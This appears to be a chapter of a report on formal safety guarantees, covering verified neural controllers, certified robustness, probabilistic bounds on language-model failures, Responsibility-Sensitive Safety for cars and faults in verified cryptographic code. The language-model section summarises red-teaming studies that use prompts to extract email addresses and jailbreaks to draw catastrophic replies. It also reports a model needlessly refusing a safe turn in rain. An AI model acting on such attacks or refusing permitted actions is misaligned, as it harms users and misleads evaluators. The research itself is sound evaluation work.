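In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) tested a new verification tool, CLIPPER, on 12 problems from a 2025 competition, including cruise control and the control of an aircraft's attitude. The required property holds in eight of them, and CLIPPER proved it in six, taking between half a second and over 14 minutes. Neither CLIPPER nor the five tools they compared it with could solve the other two, a quadrotor and a docking spacecraft. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) had already listed the docking problem as one that no tool could verify. Akinwande and colleagues still regard scale as the main obstacle, and their problems run for at most 50 time steps.

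Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, object that a guarantee lasting seconds is often too short, since a cruise control, for example, must be safe however long the trip. Their method first uses the physics to prove that if a car is in a certain set of safe states and chooses a permitted acceleration, it will not hit the car in front and will still be in the safe set at the next decision. The second step is to prove that the network chooses a permitted acceleration in every safe state. Repeating the argument at each decision then proves safety for unlimited time.

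Like the Reluplex properties, the second proof concerns a single output, but the researchers derived its property from a proof about collisions. This derivation supplies the satisfaction argument missing from the ten ACAS Xu properties. The result still depends on assumptions about the environment, in this example that the car in front drives at constant speed. Teuber and colleagues also applied the method to networks for vertical collision avoidance. They proved safety for unlimited time in some scenarios and, in others, mapped all the regions where safety fails.

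Another approach guarantees that the networks agree with the original table. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, compare a network's answers with the table at every point on a grid and store the correct answer wherever the two differ. At run time the system checks this store first and uses the network only if there is no entry. In the best designs, the network gets at least 97 per cent of the points right by itself, and the combined system is nearly a thousand times smaller than the table for horizontal turns.

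Such a system reproduces the table's decisions exactly at the grid points, which removes errors introduced by the compression. But matching the table rules out a near collision only if the table itself does, and its designers optimised it for average performance under uncertainty. Bak and Tran did not run their encounters on the original table, so their results do not show whether the table would have produced the same turn in the tail chase.

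## Certified robustness of classifiers and language models

An ACAS Xu network takes five numbers, so an engineer can write down the situations in which a given advisory would be wrong. But an image classifier takes tens of thousands of pixel values, and nobody has a formula for all the pictures that show a stop sign. Researchers instead prove a property they can state precisely, namely that the classifier gives the same label to an image and every slightly altered copy of it. With language models, they bound how often a model fails a fixed check on a stated set of prompts.

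### What a robustness certificate guarantees

Research on certified robustness began with adversarial examples. An attacker changes the pixels of a correctly labelled image so slightly that people see no difference, but the classifier then mislabels it. Many proposed defences worked only until someone tried a better attack. A robustness certificate is a proof, for one image, that no change smaller than a stated distance alters the label, whatever method the attacker uses.

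Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a formula for this distance that works for classifiers of any size. Randomized smoothing turns an ordinary classifier into a "smoothed" one:

1. Make many copies of the image and add random noise to every pixel value, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ (sigma).
2. Run the ordinary classifier on all the copies. The label it gives most often is the smoothed classifier's answer.
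3. From the counts, calculate a number p such that the winning label's true share is almost certainly at least p.
4. If p is above one half, certify the radius R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, give no certificate.

Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations from the mean, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is about 1.16.

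The formula holds because changing the image by a distance d shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by d. Cohen and colleagues identified the classifier that this shift would affect most, and used it to show that the winning label's share cannot fall below Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). In the example, a change of 1.0 could reduce the share from 99 to 63 per cent, which is still a majority. The share could fall to 50 per cent only if the change reached 1.16. The proof assumes nothing about the network's internals, so the method worked on networks too large for exact methods such as Reluplex.

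Their tests used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They used 100,000 noisy copies of each image, and the chance of certifying too large a radius was at most 0.1 per cent. The best smoothed classifiers correctly labelled and certified 49 per cent of the photographs at a radius of 0.5, 37 per cent at 1.0 and 12 per cent at 3.0.

These distances are small. The distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in their pixel values, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. Turning a patch of 10 by 10 pixels from black to white changes 300 values by 1, because each pixel has three colour values, so the distance is √300, or about 17.3. That is 15 times the certified radius in the example, although the patch covers only 0.2 per cent of a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. Even if all 100,000 copies received the same label, R would be only about 1.9.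 The certificate therefore gives no information about whether the patch would change the label.

### Attackers who do not need small changes

Suppose the hazard is that someone makes a self-driving car misread a road sign. A robustness certificate rules this out only with further assumptions about the world: the classifier labels the unaltered sign correctly, attackers keep their changes within the certified radius, and no change that small alters what the sign means.

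In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) found well over fifty papers on defences that assume the attacker receives a random image and may change it only by a small distance. They then looked for real attackers and sorted them by the limits those attackers work under.

| Limit on the attacker | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody can tell the altered item from the original | No convincing example found |
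| A given item keeps its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| The item looks innocent | A disguise that gets a banned person past a face-recognition camera and a guard |
| The item delivers some content | Spam or malware |
| None | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

Someone streaming a pirated boxing match can make large, obvious changes to the picture to avoid detection, because viewers don't mind if it is cropped. Stop signs were probably the most common example in the papers, but an attacker who wants cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down. Every certificate for pictures of the upright sign would still be true. Distance between images is also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is hard to see, but usually counts as a large change.

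Attackers can also exploit a classifier's mistakes on ordinary images by submitting unaltered images until one is misclassified, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. The later randomized smoothing results show how a stronger certificate can make this attack easier. The classifier that did best at a radius of 0.5 labelled 67 per cent of unaltered photographs correctly, while the one that did best at 3.0 labelled 44 per cent correctly because it classified noisier copies.

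### Small changes that alter what people see

The remaining assumption is that a change within the certified distance leaves the correct label the same. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested it on handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images. They attacked a classifier with a proof that it would keep the right label on at least 87 per cent of the test images if no pixel value changed by more than 0.4. (This proof limits the change to each pixel, not the total distance.)

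A limit of 0.4 per pixel is large enough for an attacker to redraw a digit, fading the white strokes from 1 to 0.6 and adding new ones by lightening parts of the black background from 0 to 0.4.

The researchers made altered digits in two ways. For each of 100 test images, a program found the closest image of a different digit, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and used it to guide the changes. One of the researchers also altered 50 images by hand in a pixel editor, trying to turn each into another digit without breaking the limit. Then 40 people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. Everybody gave the same answer on 98 out of 100 unaltered digits.

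At least 70 per cent of the people agreed on a new digit for 37 per cent of the program's images and 88 per cent of the handmade ones. The classifier kept the original label on 96 per cent of the program's images, much as the proof would suggest, but its label matched the people's on only 63 per cent of those images and 12 per cent of the handmade ones. Tramèr and colleagues call the proof "mathematically correct", but say the classifier does not achieve 87 per cent accuracy under attack, because the proof counts the original label as correct even when the image no longer shows that digit.

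Training for robustness made this failure more common. On the program's images that had changed people's minds, an ordinary classifier agreed with people 51 per cent of the time, while five classifiers designed to resist small changes agreed between 8 and 27 per cent of the time. A further test found that the larger the changes used in training, the less often the classifier agreed with people.

A better measure of distance would solve the problem if it placed every image of a 3 closer to all other 3s than to any 5. But Tramèr and colleagues proved that finding such a measure is as hard as building a perfect classifier, because anyone with the measure could label a new image by finding the nearest labelled example.

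They used MNIST because it was the only image task on which classifiers then resisted sizeable changes. On ImageNet, the certified distances were too small for this attack. However, in one photograph they showed, a change of distance 19 replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same distance made no visible difference. A certificate large enough to cover the noise would also require the classifier to call the pineapple a goldfinch.

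### The defence of certificates

Ian Goodfellow helped propose the distance-based test and also co-wrote the paper by Gilmer and colleagues. According to that paper, the test's proposers meant it as a toy problem that would be easy to score, and hoped that its solutions would carry over to harder problems. The best solutions turned out to optimise the score directly, and did not seem to help against other attacks.

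*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) answers yes, arguing that resisting small changes is a minimal requirement for using a classifier where security matters, and that certification ends the cycle of broken defences. Gilmer and colleagues counted 18 defences that later work had shown to be weaker than reported, so ending the cycle is a real gain. A label that changes when nobody can see a difference in the image is a fault, and a certificate rules it out for a given image and radius. But robustness can have drawbacks even at small distances. Tramèr and colleagues found that classifiers trained to resist pixel changes below 0.1 were already more vulnerable than ordinary ones to their altered digits.

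In a safety case, a certificate can therefore support a narrow claim about small changes, but the engineers need other evidence about stickers, missing signs and ordinary mistakes. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) warn in *Position* that people often expect more of certificates. They describe a mismatch between how researchers present certificates and what certificates can do, and see a security risk in users trusting "guaranteed" robustness.

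### Bounding every reply to one prompt

Distance is even less useful for text, since adding the word "not" can reverse a request. Work from 2025 and 2026 on language models instead bounds the probability that a model's reply passes or fails some check.

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) does this for all the replies a model could give to one prompt. A language model writes in tokens (words or parts of words), and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. BEAVER builds a tree of these possibilities, always extending the most probable unfinished reply, and runs the check on each finished one. If replies with a total probability of 55 per cent have passed, 15 per cent have failed and 30 per cent are unfinished, the probability of passing must be between 55 and 85 per cent. These bounds are certain, unlike an estimate from a sample, and they tighten as the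 search continues.

In one test, Wadhwa and colleagues checked whether models' replies contained any of 3,294 email addresses from the Enron corpus, a public collection of company emails. They combined requests for addresses with system prompts (standing instructions to the model) designed to make the model reveal them. They called a prompt risky if the reply had more than a 10 per cent chance of containing a listed address. For each of five models, they showed with 95 per cent confidence that at least 42 per cent of such prompts were risky.

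This is strong evidence of a leak, but a good result would be weaker evidence of privacy. The check would not detect a home address, an email address missing from the list, or a listed address that the model spells out in words. Replies were limited to 16 tokens, so the check would also miss anything a model revealed later in a longer answer. Wadhwa and colleagues say that their guarantees are relative to the specification, and that harmfulness has no complete formal specification.

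They also tested models that write out their reasoning before answering. The reasoning sometimes contained draft code that passed a security check. For 22 per cent of these drafts from one model and 49 per cent from another, the final answer still had more than a 10 per cent chance of failing the check. Certifying the draft would therefore not have established that the answer was secure.

### Tests that penalise caution

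Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) introduce Lumos, a programming language for describing a range of prompts and how a model should respond to them. A Lumos program draws prompts at random, checks the replies, and calculates an interval for the probability of a correct reply.

In one test, Chaudhary and colleagues asked Qwen2-VL whether a right turn was possible in simulated road scenes. With 95 per cent confidence, its accuracy was between 78 and 88 per cent in clear weather and between 3 and 10 per cent in heavy rain. They describe the heavy-rain result as a critical safety failure, with "incorrect and unsafe responses" at least 90 per cent of the time.

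But the road was clear in every scene, so the correct answer was always yes. The model erred by refusing a turn it could have made. In the example they print, it advises against turning because of poor visibility, and they remark that the rain made it more cautious than necessary. A model that always answered yes would get all 200 scenes right and earn a certified accuracy of at least 98 per cent. This test cannot detect that such a model would also approve a turn into a cyclist.

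The braking test is more relevant to the hazard because only some scenes contain a barrier. One model, Llava, output that the road was clear when a barrier stood in front of the car. But the certified figure combines missed barriers with unnecessary stops, and only a missed barrier leads directly to a crash.

The settings that control how a model selects each word also affect the result. Chaudhary and colleagues tested Qwen3 (4B) with prompts designed to extract email addresses. Using one reply per prompt and the model's default settings, they estimated a 94 to 99 per cent probability that a reply would contain no private data. When they used BEAVER to cover all possible replies, the bounds on that probability averaged 52 to 76 per cent. The default-setting figure would provide little assurance if users could change the settings.

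### Conversations drawn at random

*How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) bounds the risk of catastrophic replies over whole conversations. Its method, C3LLM, starts with a harmful request and generates 100 related but milder questions. It links questions with similar meanings and draws sequences of them according to fixed rules. For each set of rules, the researchers sampled 50 sequences, and GPT-4o judged whether the replies were catastrophic. DeepSeek-R1 had the worst result. In cybercrime scenarios with added jailbreaks (text meant to overcome a model's refusals), the median interval for its probability of a catastrophic reply was 72 to 94 per cent.

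Amazon's Nova Premier had a median interval of 0 to 7.1 per cent under the same rules. A sample of 50 conversations with no catastrophic replies gives this interval, which is still consistent with a rate as high as one in 14. Lowering the upper limit to one in 10,000 would take about 37,000 conversations, all without a catastrophic reply.

Changing how questions are drawn can change the result considerably. For Claude Sonnet 4 in cybercrime scenarios, the median interval was 2.8 to 20.5 per cent with randomly chosen questions and occasional jailbreaks. It rose to 19.5 to 46.7 per cent when each question depended on whether the model had refused the previous one. Both results can be correct because they concern different sets of conversations.

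A real attacker does not have to follow either set of rules. An attacker who finds one sequence that works can use it every time, however rare it is in the sample. Similarly, the random flight simulations missed near collisions that a deliberate search found. The bound also does not cover harm that an attacker assembles from several conversations, each of which the judge would pass.

*C-SafeGen* (2026) uses a calibration set, examples on which the developers have measured the system's failures, to calculate an upper limit on the risk of unsafe output. The limit holds with a probability that the developers choose, but it applies to real use only if users' prompts resemble those in the calibration set.

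*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) studies very rare harmful replies, but covers only single questions to models that do not reason before answering. A small change to the formula could extend its method to reasoning models. Extending it to conversations would require a model of how users respond to what the AI writes, and extending it to AI agents that run commands would also require a model of what those commands do.

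## Driving rules proved to avoid blame for collisions

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of mathematical rules for self-driving cars, comes with a proof about how the cars move, whereas the certificates for classifiers and language models cover what a system outputs. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proves that a car following the rules never hits the car ahead from behind, and that no collisions occur if every road user follows them. Both results rest on assumptions about brakes, roads and other people. A car that follows the rules may still be in a collision if somebody else breaks them, but it does not count as responsible under RSS.

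### The case for a definition based on responsibility

Shalev-Shwartz and his colleagues at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving technology, put the risk of a fatal accident at about one in a million per hour of human driving. They thought the public would expect machines to be a thousand times safer. Confirming such a rate by test driving would take about 30 billion miles, and engineers would have to start again after every software change. Engineers could simulate the miles, but showing that the simulator reproduces how human drivers react is as hard as validating the car.

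They therefore wanted a proof, but no proof can guarantee that a car will never be in an accident. A car surrounded by others in the middle lane of a busy highway cannot avoid a collision if one of them steers into it, and the only way to keep it out of such positions is to leave it parked.

"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" introduces Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which turns one interpretation of the duty of care in tort law into formulas. This duty requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. The formulas are based on five rules: do not hit someone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on right of way, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another. They were meant to match people's judgements about fault, allow normal driving, and be simple enough for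 engineers to prove that a car obeys them.

### The safe following distance

The rule against hitting someone from behind requires a minimum distance between two cars driving in the same direction:

d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² / 2b − v₂² / 2B

Here v₁ is the speed of the rear car and v₂ that of the front car. The rear car needs a response time ρ before it brakes, and may be accelerating at up to a during that time. It then brakes at b or more, while the front car brakes at B or less. (If the result is negative, d is zero.)

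Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the response time is 1 second, a is 3 m/s², b is 4 m/s² and B is 8 m/s². The rear car could cover 21.5 metres before it brakes and reach 23 metres per second. It would then need 23²/8 ≈ 66.1 metres to stop, while the front car would need 20²/16 = 25 metres. The safe distance is therefore

21.5 + 66.1 − 25 ≈ 62.6 metres.

When the distance falls below d, the rear car must make the "proper response", which is to start braking at b or more within its response time and continue until the distance is safe again or it has stopped. By the definition of d, it cannot hit the front car while doing this. Because it ends up either at a safe distance or standing still, the same argument applies the next time the distance falls below d. This is a closed-loop property that holds for unlimited time, which nobody had proved for the ACAS Xu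 networks. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a proof, in the theorem prover KeYmaera X, of this part of RSS, the absence of collisions in the direction of travel.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues added similar definitions for sideways movement, junctions, pedestrians and hidden road users. They then proved that no collisions can occur if all road users comply.

The claim about responsibility needs no such proof because it follows from a definition. A road user is responsible for an accident if it did not make the proper response, so a car that follows the rules is blameless. This definition would mean little if accidents could happen when everyone followed the rules, but the no-collision theorem shows that they cannot. An accident can still have no responsible party. Suppose a car swerves at the last moment to avoid a stationary vehicle, and the car behind it, which had kept a safe distance,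 hits that vehicle. No one is responsible, because the driver who crashed had followed the rules and the driver who broke them by swerving was not in the collision.

### When the road is wet

Suppose the road is wet and the rear car can brake at only 3 m/s². The safe distance rises to about 84.7 metres. If the rear car's software still uses the dry-road value of 4 m/s², the car stays 62.6 metres back, 22 metres too close. If the front car then brakes at 8 m/s², the rear car could hit it at up to 11.5 metres per second (about 41 km/h). Rain would normally reduce the front car's braking too, but even if B fell to 6 m/s², the safe distance would still be 76.3 metres.

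The theorem is still true, because it concerns a car that can brake at 4 m/s² or more, but here that assumption about the environment is false. Under the RSS definition, the car would even be responsible for the crash, since it did not brake as hard as the proper response requires. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that the values can differ for wet roads, ice and snow, and want regulators to set reasonable ones. Extreme caution would be impractical, because a car that allowed for the front car stopping instantly would have to treat every car ahead as stationary, and in the dry-road example would need a gap of 87.6 metres.

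Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, examined how hard it is to get these values right. Intel, which then owned Mobileye, funded the work and employed Weast, so the critique came from people who wanted RSS to succeed. They list many things that change how well a car brakes, including tyres, hot or wet brakes, slopes, bends and gravel. Knowing the average condition of the road is not enough, because the front car may brake on a cleared track through the snow while the car behind brakes on ice slightly to one side.

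For two cars travelling at 25 metres per second, the calculated safe distance is 40.5 metres if the front car can brake at up to 1 g (9.8 m/s²) and the rear car at 0.6 g or more. If ice reduces the rear car's guaranteed braking to 0.05 g, the distance rises to 695.3 metres. Keeping that longer distance at all times would make the car useless in good weather. Some events also break the assumptions however carefully engineers choose the numbers. The front car might hit a boulder that has fallen onto the road and stop faster than any brakes could manage, or another car might cut in too close.

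Koopman and colleagues also found that the distance formula is wrong when the rear car has the better brakes. The formula compares where the two cars come to rest, but they can collide before that. For example, suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, the front car brakes at 3 m/s² and the rear car at 8 m/s², and the other values are the same as in the first example. The formula gives a safe distance of zero because the rear car stops in a shorter distance. But the rear car gains 3 metres on the front car during its response time and another 3.6 metres while braking to the front car's speed, so it needs a gap of more than 6.6 metres. The published proof does not cover this case because it assumes that the rear car's guaranteed braking is weaker than the front car's maximum. An engineer who used the formula without that condition could let a car follow a badly braking truck too closely.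 Koopman and colleagues supply a corrected formula.

To handle uncertainty about the road, they propose dividing a car's operating conditions into many small regions, such as "flat, dry highway" or "icy hill". Engineers would prove a safe distance for the worst case in each region, and the car would estimate which region it is in. This keeps probabilities out of the proofs and leaves one explicit assumption, that the car has chosen the right region. The choice of region can also make the car more cautious based on context. For example, a ball rolling into the street would put the car into a region where a child is expected to follow. But a car that mistakes ice for dry road would keep a distance of 40.5 metres when it needs nearly 700, and the proof for the dry region would not apply.

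### When the car is not to blame

Even with better estimates of the road, a car could follow the rules and still hit someone. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a pedestrian waiting at a red light while a car approaches on green. The car may assume that the pedestrian will stay on the sidewalk, and can "drive at a normal speed, without worrying about the pedestrian". If the pedestrian steps out when the car is too close to stop, and the car hits them, "the vehicle is not responsible".

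In a hypothetical example, a car driving at 50 km/h takes half a second to respond and then brakes at 8 m/s². A pedestrian steps out 10 metres ahead. The car covers about 7 metres before it starts to brake and hits the pedestrian at about 43 km/h. At 30 km/h, it would have stopped after 8.5 metres. If both speeds are normal for that road, the car is equally blameless at either, even though driving at the lower speed would have prevented the collision.

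Here the car can hit the pedestrian even if its sensors are perfect and its brakes work exactly as assumed. The theorem that no collisions occur if everyone complies doesn't apply, because the pedestrian did not comply. The claim that the car is not responsible is still true, but the hazard is injury. In the W, S, R scheme, the proof uses avoiding blame as the requirement R, when the pedestrian's safety depends on avoiding injury.

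RSS protects people who make mistakes in many situations. If a pedestrian enters the road at a safe distance, the car has to brake, regardless of who has priority. On a typical residential street, pedestrians have priority, and a car must be able to stop outside a circle of 50 centimetres around someone standing there. The radius is calculated by assuming that the person reacts within half a second and accelerates and brakes at 2 m/s². But the rules let the car assume that a child hidden behind a parked car will not suddenly run out. Koopman and colleagues agree that treating every parked car as if it hid such a child would bring traffic to a standstill. Any driving rule has to accept some risk here, and a safety case should state the size of that risk, which cannot be inferred from a finding that the car would not be at fault.

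### "Provable safety modulo assumptions"

*Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]*, a post on the forum LessWrong, presents RSS as a template for proving things about AI in the physical world. It replies to sceptics of guaranteed safe AI, a programme that seeks proofs about AI systems relative to a model of the world. The author proposes three layers: a verified operating-system core, driving software that provably obeys RSS, and conventional reliability figures for the sensors. A neural network could do the driving, with simpler verified code blocking any command that breaks the rules. One reader expected this code either to block so much that the car would drive badly or to allow actions that nobody could prove safe. The author thought most of the rules come down to limiting speed, which is easy to check.

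The post originally claimed that if all cars obeyed the rules, they would "only have accidents if their sensors are incorrect". Another reader called this "a total misrepresentation", citing slippery roads, misread road layouts and pedestrians who do not follow RSS. The author changed "have" to "cause" and added exceptions for pedestrians who jump out, illegal acts and lightning strikes. The reader was right about the original sentence, because the no-collision theorem requires every road user to comply, not only cars. The two still disagreed after the correction about whether the weaker claim was worth proving. The author argued that safety among many people has always meant each person behaving responsibly, and that a safe driver can still be hit by a reckless one. The reader did not think anyone cares about responsibility for its own sake, and thought the main difficulty was getting from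 a simplified model to real outcomes.

Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist, commented that nobody can prove safety in an open world, where toddlers, deer and new kinds of scooter move in ways that no model covers. He suggested the phrase "provable safety modulo assumptions", which the author added to the title, and measuring progress by how far researchers can reduce the assumptions. This would be a good measure of progress on the wet-road problem, but it would not help with the pedestrian at the red light, because even a proof with no assumptions would show only that the car was not to blame for a collision.

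The post acknowledges that blamelessness is too weak a standard in some areas. An AI system that explained how to make a bioweapon would not itself have caused any attack that followed, but its developers should still prevent it from giving the explanation.

### Standards and regulation in 2025 and 2026

Mobileye still uses RSS. Its *MaaS and robotaxis at scale*, published in June 2026, names RSS as one of the company's two key safety frameworks. According to Fierce Sensors' *New safety standard governs self-driving cars*, the developers of IEEE 2846, an industry standard published in 2022 by the engineering association IEEE, drew on RSS among other research.

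The standard lists the minimum assumptions about other road users that developers must consider in their safety models. IEEE (2026) reports that a guide to applying it followed in April 2025, and an amendment covering more situations and road users in May 2026. Waymo, Zoox and Nvidia are among the working group's eight voting members, but Mobileye and Intel are not. IEEE excludes errors in perception and prediction from the standard's scope and says that the standard "does not guarantee the safety of the overall system in all scenarios". A company can therefore comply with it and still have to show that its cars correctly detect pedestrians and estimate the road's grip.

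Regulators have chosen a broader approach than a single set of formulas. On June 24, 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems, which Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes as built around a safety case. One of the two texts, UN Regulation 185, is still in a six-month objection period. According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, the drafts rely less on pass/fail tests than on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring of cars in service. In the United States, the road safety regulator began updating its voluntary guidance in July 2026 and has proposed a chapter on safety cases.

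The UN rules require manufacturers to show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk. The systems must also match a competent and careful human driver, according to *The End of Fragmented AV Regulation*, a blog post by Applied Intuition, which sells software for developing such vehicles. A proof that a car obeys RSS could be evidence of careful driving. But to show that the risk is acceptable, a manufacturer would also have to estimate how often other people break the rules around its cars and how badly they are hurt when they do.

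## Verified cryptographic code and the faults its proofs did not cover

Verified software can fail because of the unverified code around it. In February 2026, the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi began publishing reports of faults in two libraries from Cryspen, a company that specialises in formal verification. Most of the faults were in code that no proof covered. The dispute that followed was largely about whether Cryspen had made clear to users which code its proofs covered.

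Both sides had commercial interests. Cryspen offers verification services, and Kobeissi's firm, Symbolic Software, does cryptographic audits. In May 2026 the firm also released a free competitor to one of the two libraries. Symbolic Software's *hpke-ng* (2026) describes the new library as faster and smaller.

### What Cryspen had proved

The libraries are libcrux, a collection of cryptographic algorithms in the programming language Rust, and hpke-rs, which implements HPKE, a standard for encrypting messages to the holder of a public key. The messaging app Signal uses libcrux for ML-KEM, which lets two parties agree on a secret key and is meant to resist attacks by quantum computers.

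To verify an algorithm, Cryspen's developers write a specification in F*, a language for programs and proofs. A tool called Hax translates the Rust code into F*, which checks the translation against the specification. In *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* (2025), Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, described the ML-KEM code as "formally verified for panic-freedom, functional correctness, and secret independence". This means that the code does not crash, it computes the right function, and secret values do not affect which steps it takes. He added that the proofs for Signal's own new code covered only its core.

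Other descriptions were broader. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026) quotes Cryspen as offering "the highest level of assurance" and code "free of bugs".

Verification covered only part of some algorithms. For the signature scheme ML-DSA, the build system listed 27 modules for verification, mostly arithmetic and encoding, according to Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen’s libcrux* (2026). The build system put the top-level code that generates keys, signs messages and checks signatures on a separate list of modules that it accepts without checking their proofs.

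### The thirteen faults

In *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi (2026) counts thirteen vulnerabilities, eleven of them new. Nine were in unverified code and four in specifications or proofs. The table divides these four further because a wrong specification and a false proof have different consequences for a safety argument.

| Kind | Fault | Effect on users |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified code | Message counter returns to zero | Repeated keystreams |
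| Unverified code | Missing check for an all-zero shared secret | An attacker can make session keys predictable |
| Unverified code | Different byte orders in different versions of the code | Decryption failures in Signal |
| Unverified code | Wrong arguments in a fallback for some ARM processors | Wrong keys and invalid signatures |
| Unverified code | Decryption error not handled | One malformed message crashes the program |
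| Unverified code | Signature check uses the wrong size limit | Accepts signatures it should reject |
| Unverified code | Signature check skips the last of a series of counts | Accepts signatures it should reject |
| Unverified code | ECDSA signatures have two valid forms | Anyone can make a second valid signature from the first |
| Unverified code | Ed25519 key generation discards 5 random bits | 2²⁵¹ possible keys instead of 2²⁵⁶ |
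| Wrong specification | ML-KEM decompression rounds incorrectly | None reported |
| Wrong specification | ML-KEM encryption omits a conversion | None reported |
| Verification in doubt | Lemma claims that 12-bit numbers fit in one bit | None reported |
| Verification in doubt | Definition of multiplication squares one number | None reported |

The faults vary greatly in severity. Nobody can search 2²⁵¹ keys, for example, whereas the counter fault could expose messages.

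HPKE encrypts each message in a session with a number that must never repeat under the same key. In hpke-rs this number came from a 32-bit counter, which has about 4.3 billion values. When a Rust program adds one to the largest value, it stops with an error in debug mode, but in release mode, which developers use for finished products, the counter silently returns to zero. At 1,000 messages a second, the counter would return to zero after about 50 days, and later messages would reuse earlier keystreams, as in the attack on WPA2. The code's check for the end of the counter could never trigger because it compared the counter with a number too large for 32 bits to hold. RustSec's *Nonce Reuse in HPKE Context* (2026), an entry in a database of Rust vulnerabilities, rates the fault 9.3 out of 10. The fault does not affect programs that use the library's functions for sending single messages.

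Symbolic Software wrote that formal verification is not designed to catch faults like these, but it would probably have exposed the counter fault if the counter had been inside the verification boundary. Hax requires a proof that each ordinary addition stays within range, and nobody could have proved this for a counter with no working limit.

Kobeissi attributes decryption failures in Signal's post-quantum ratchet, the part of the protocol that keeps changing the keys during a conversation, to backends using different byte orders. Backends are versions of an algorithm for different processors, and libraries like libcrux contain several. A number above 255 takes up more than one byte, and a program can store the bytes in either order. The number 258 is 1 × 256 + 2, so its bytes are 1 and 2. A program that reads them in the opposite order gets 2 × 256 + 1 = 513. If one backend writes a number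 and another reads it in the opposite order, two people's devices can end up with different keys.

In a published copy of the ratchet code, *spqr-syft 0.85.3-beta.5* on docs.rs, the proof annotations at the point where Signal's code calls libcrux concern only lengths, for instance that the saved state is 2,080 bytes long and the shared secret 32. The code assumes some of these lengths without proof. Reversing the order of bytes does not change how many there are, so every such statement would still be true. The copy also includes a test that creates a key, encrypts a secret and decrypts it again, but this test would pass as long as every step used the same backend.

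The unhandled decryption error occurred in unverified code that called a verified decryption function. The function correctly returned an error when it received a forged or damaged message, but the calling code crashed on any error. The line that would have handled the error properly was commented out just below.

### Wrong specifications and unchecked proofs

In the two ML-KEM specification faults, the F* formula differed from the published standard. To decompress a d-bit number x, the standard multiplies it by 3,329, divides by 2ᵈ and rounds to the nearest whole number. Programs round by adding half the divisor and then dropping any remainder, so the formula should be

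(3329x + 2ᵈ⁻¹) / 2ᵈ

The specification's formula for decompressing a d-bit value x added 1,664 before dividing by 2ᵈ, when it should have added 2ᵈ⁻¹. Somebody had apparently copied 1,664 from the compression formula, where it is correct because that formula divides by 3,329. If d is 4 and x is 1, the correct result is 3,337 / 16, which rounds down to 208, but the specification gives 312. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code*, which uses "CE Labs" for Cryspen, reports that the specification's formula and the correct one disagree on every input. That is slightly exaggerated, since both give 0 when d is 11 and x is 0.

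A wrong specification can create a relevance gap, because a program that returned 312 would pass verification and still be wrong. But the running program correctly returned 208, so it did not meet its specification, and checking the proof should have revealed the mismatch. The build accepted the proof without checking it, although Cryspen's status document listed the module as verified. The same was true of the other specification fault, in which the encryption formula added polynomials in two incompatible forms without first converting one of them.

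Proofs sometimes succeed against a wrong specification. Bhargavan says that in the nine years people have used HACL*, an earlier verified library he worked on, its developers twice found errors in the specifications and had to change both the code and the proofs.

The last two faults concern the verification itself. One false lemma stated that a function extracting 12-bit numbers (0 to 4,095) returns only numbers that fit in a single bit. F* accepted it only because the build skipped slow proofs by default. Symbolic Software found no automated job in the repository that enabled them.

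In the other case, a function meant to define multiplication ignored its second input, so 3 times 5 came out as 9. The definition was hidden from the solver, which relied on unproved axioms describing ordinary multiplication. Symbolic Software went too far in concluding that every ML-DSA proof for the affected processors rests on false axioms. The axioms are false of the mistaken definition, but by Symbolic Software's own account they describe what the processor does. A proof that uses only the axioms could still be right about the hardware. A proof that uses both the axioms and the definition is unreliable, because the two contradict each other and anything follows from a contradiction.

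In both cases, the proofs did not establish the property they were supposed to, so neither is a relevance gap. Cryspen would have to correct and rerun the proofs before anyone could ask whether the property matters.

### The developers' reply and what each side conceded

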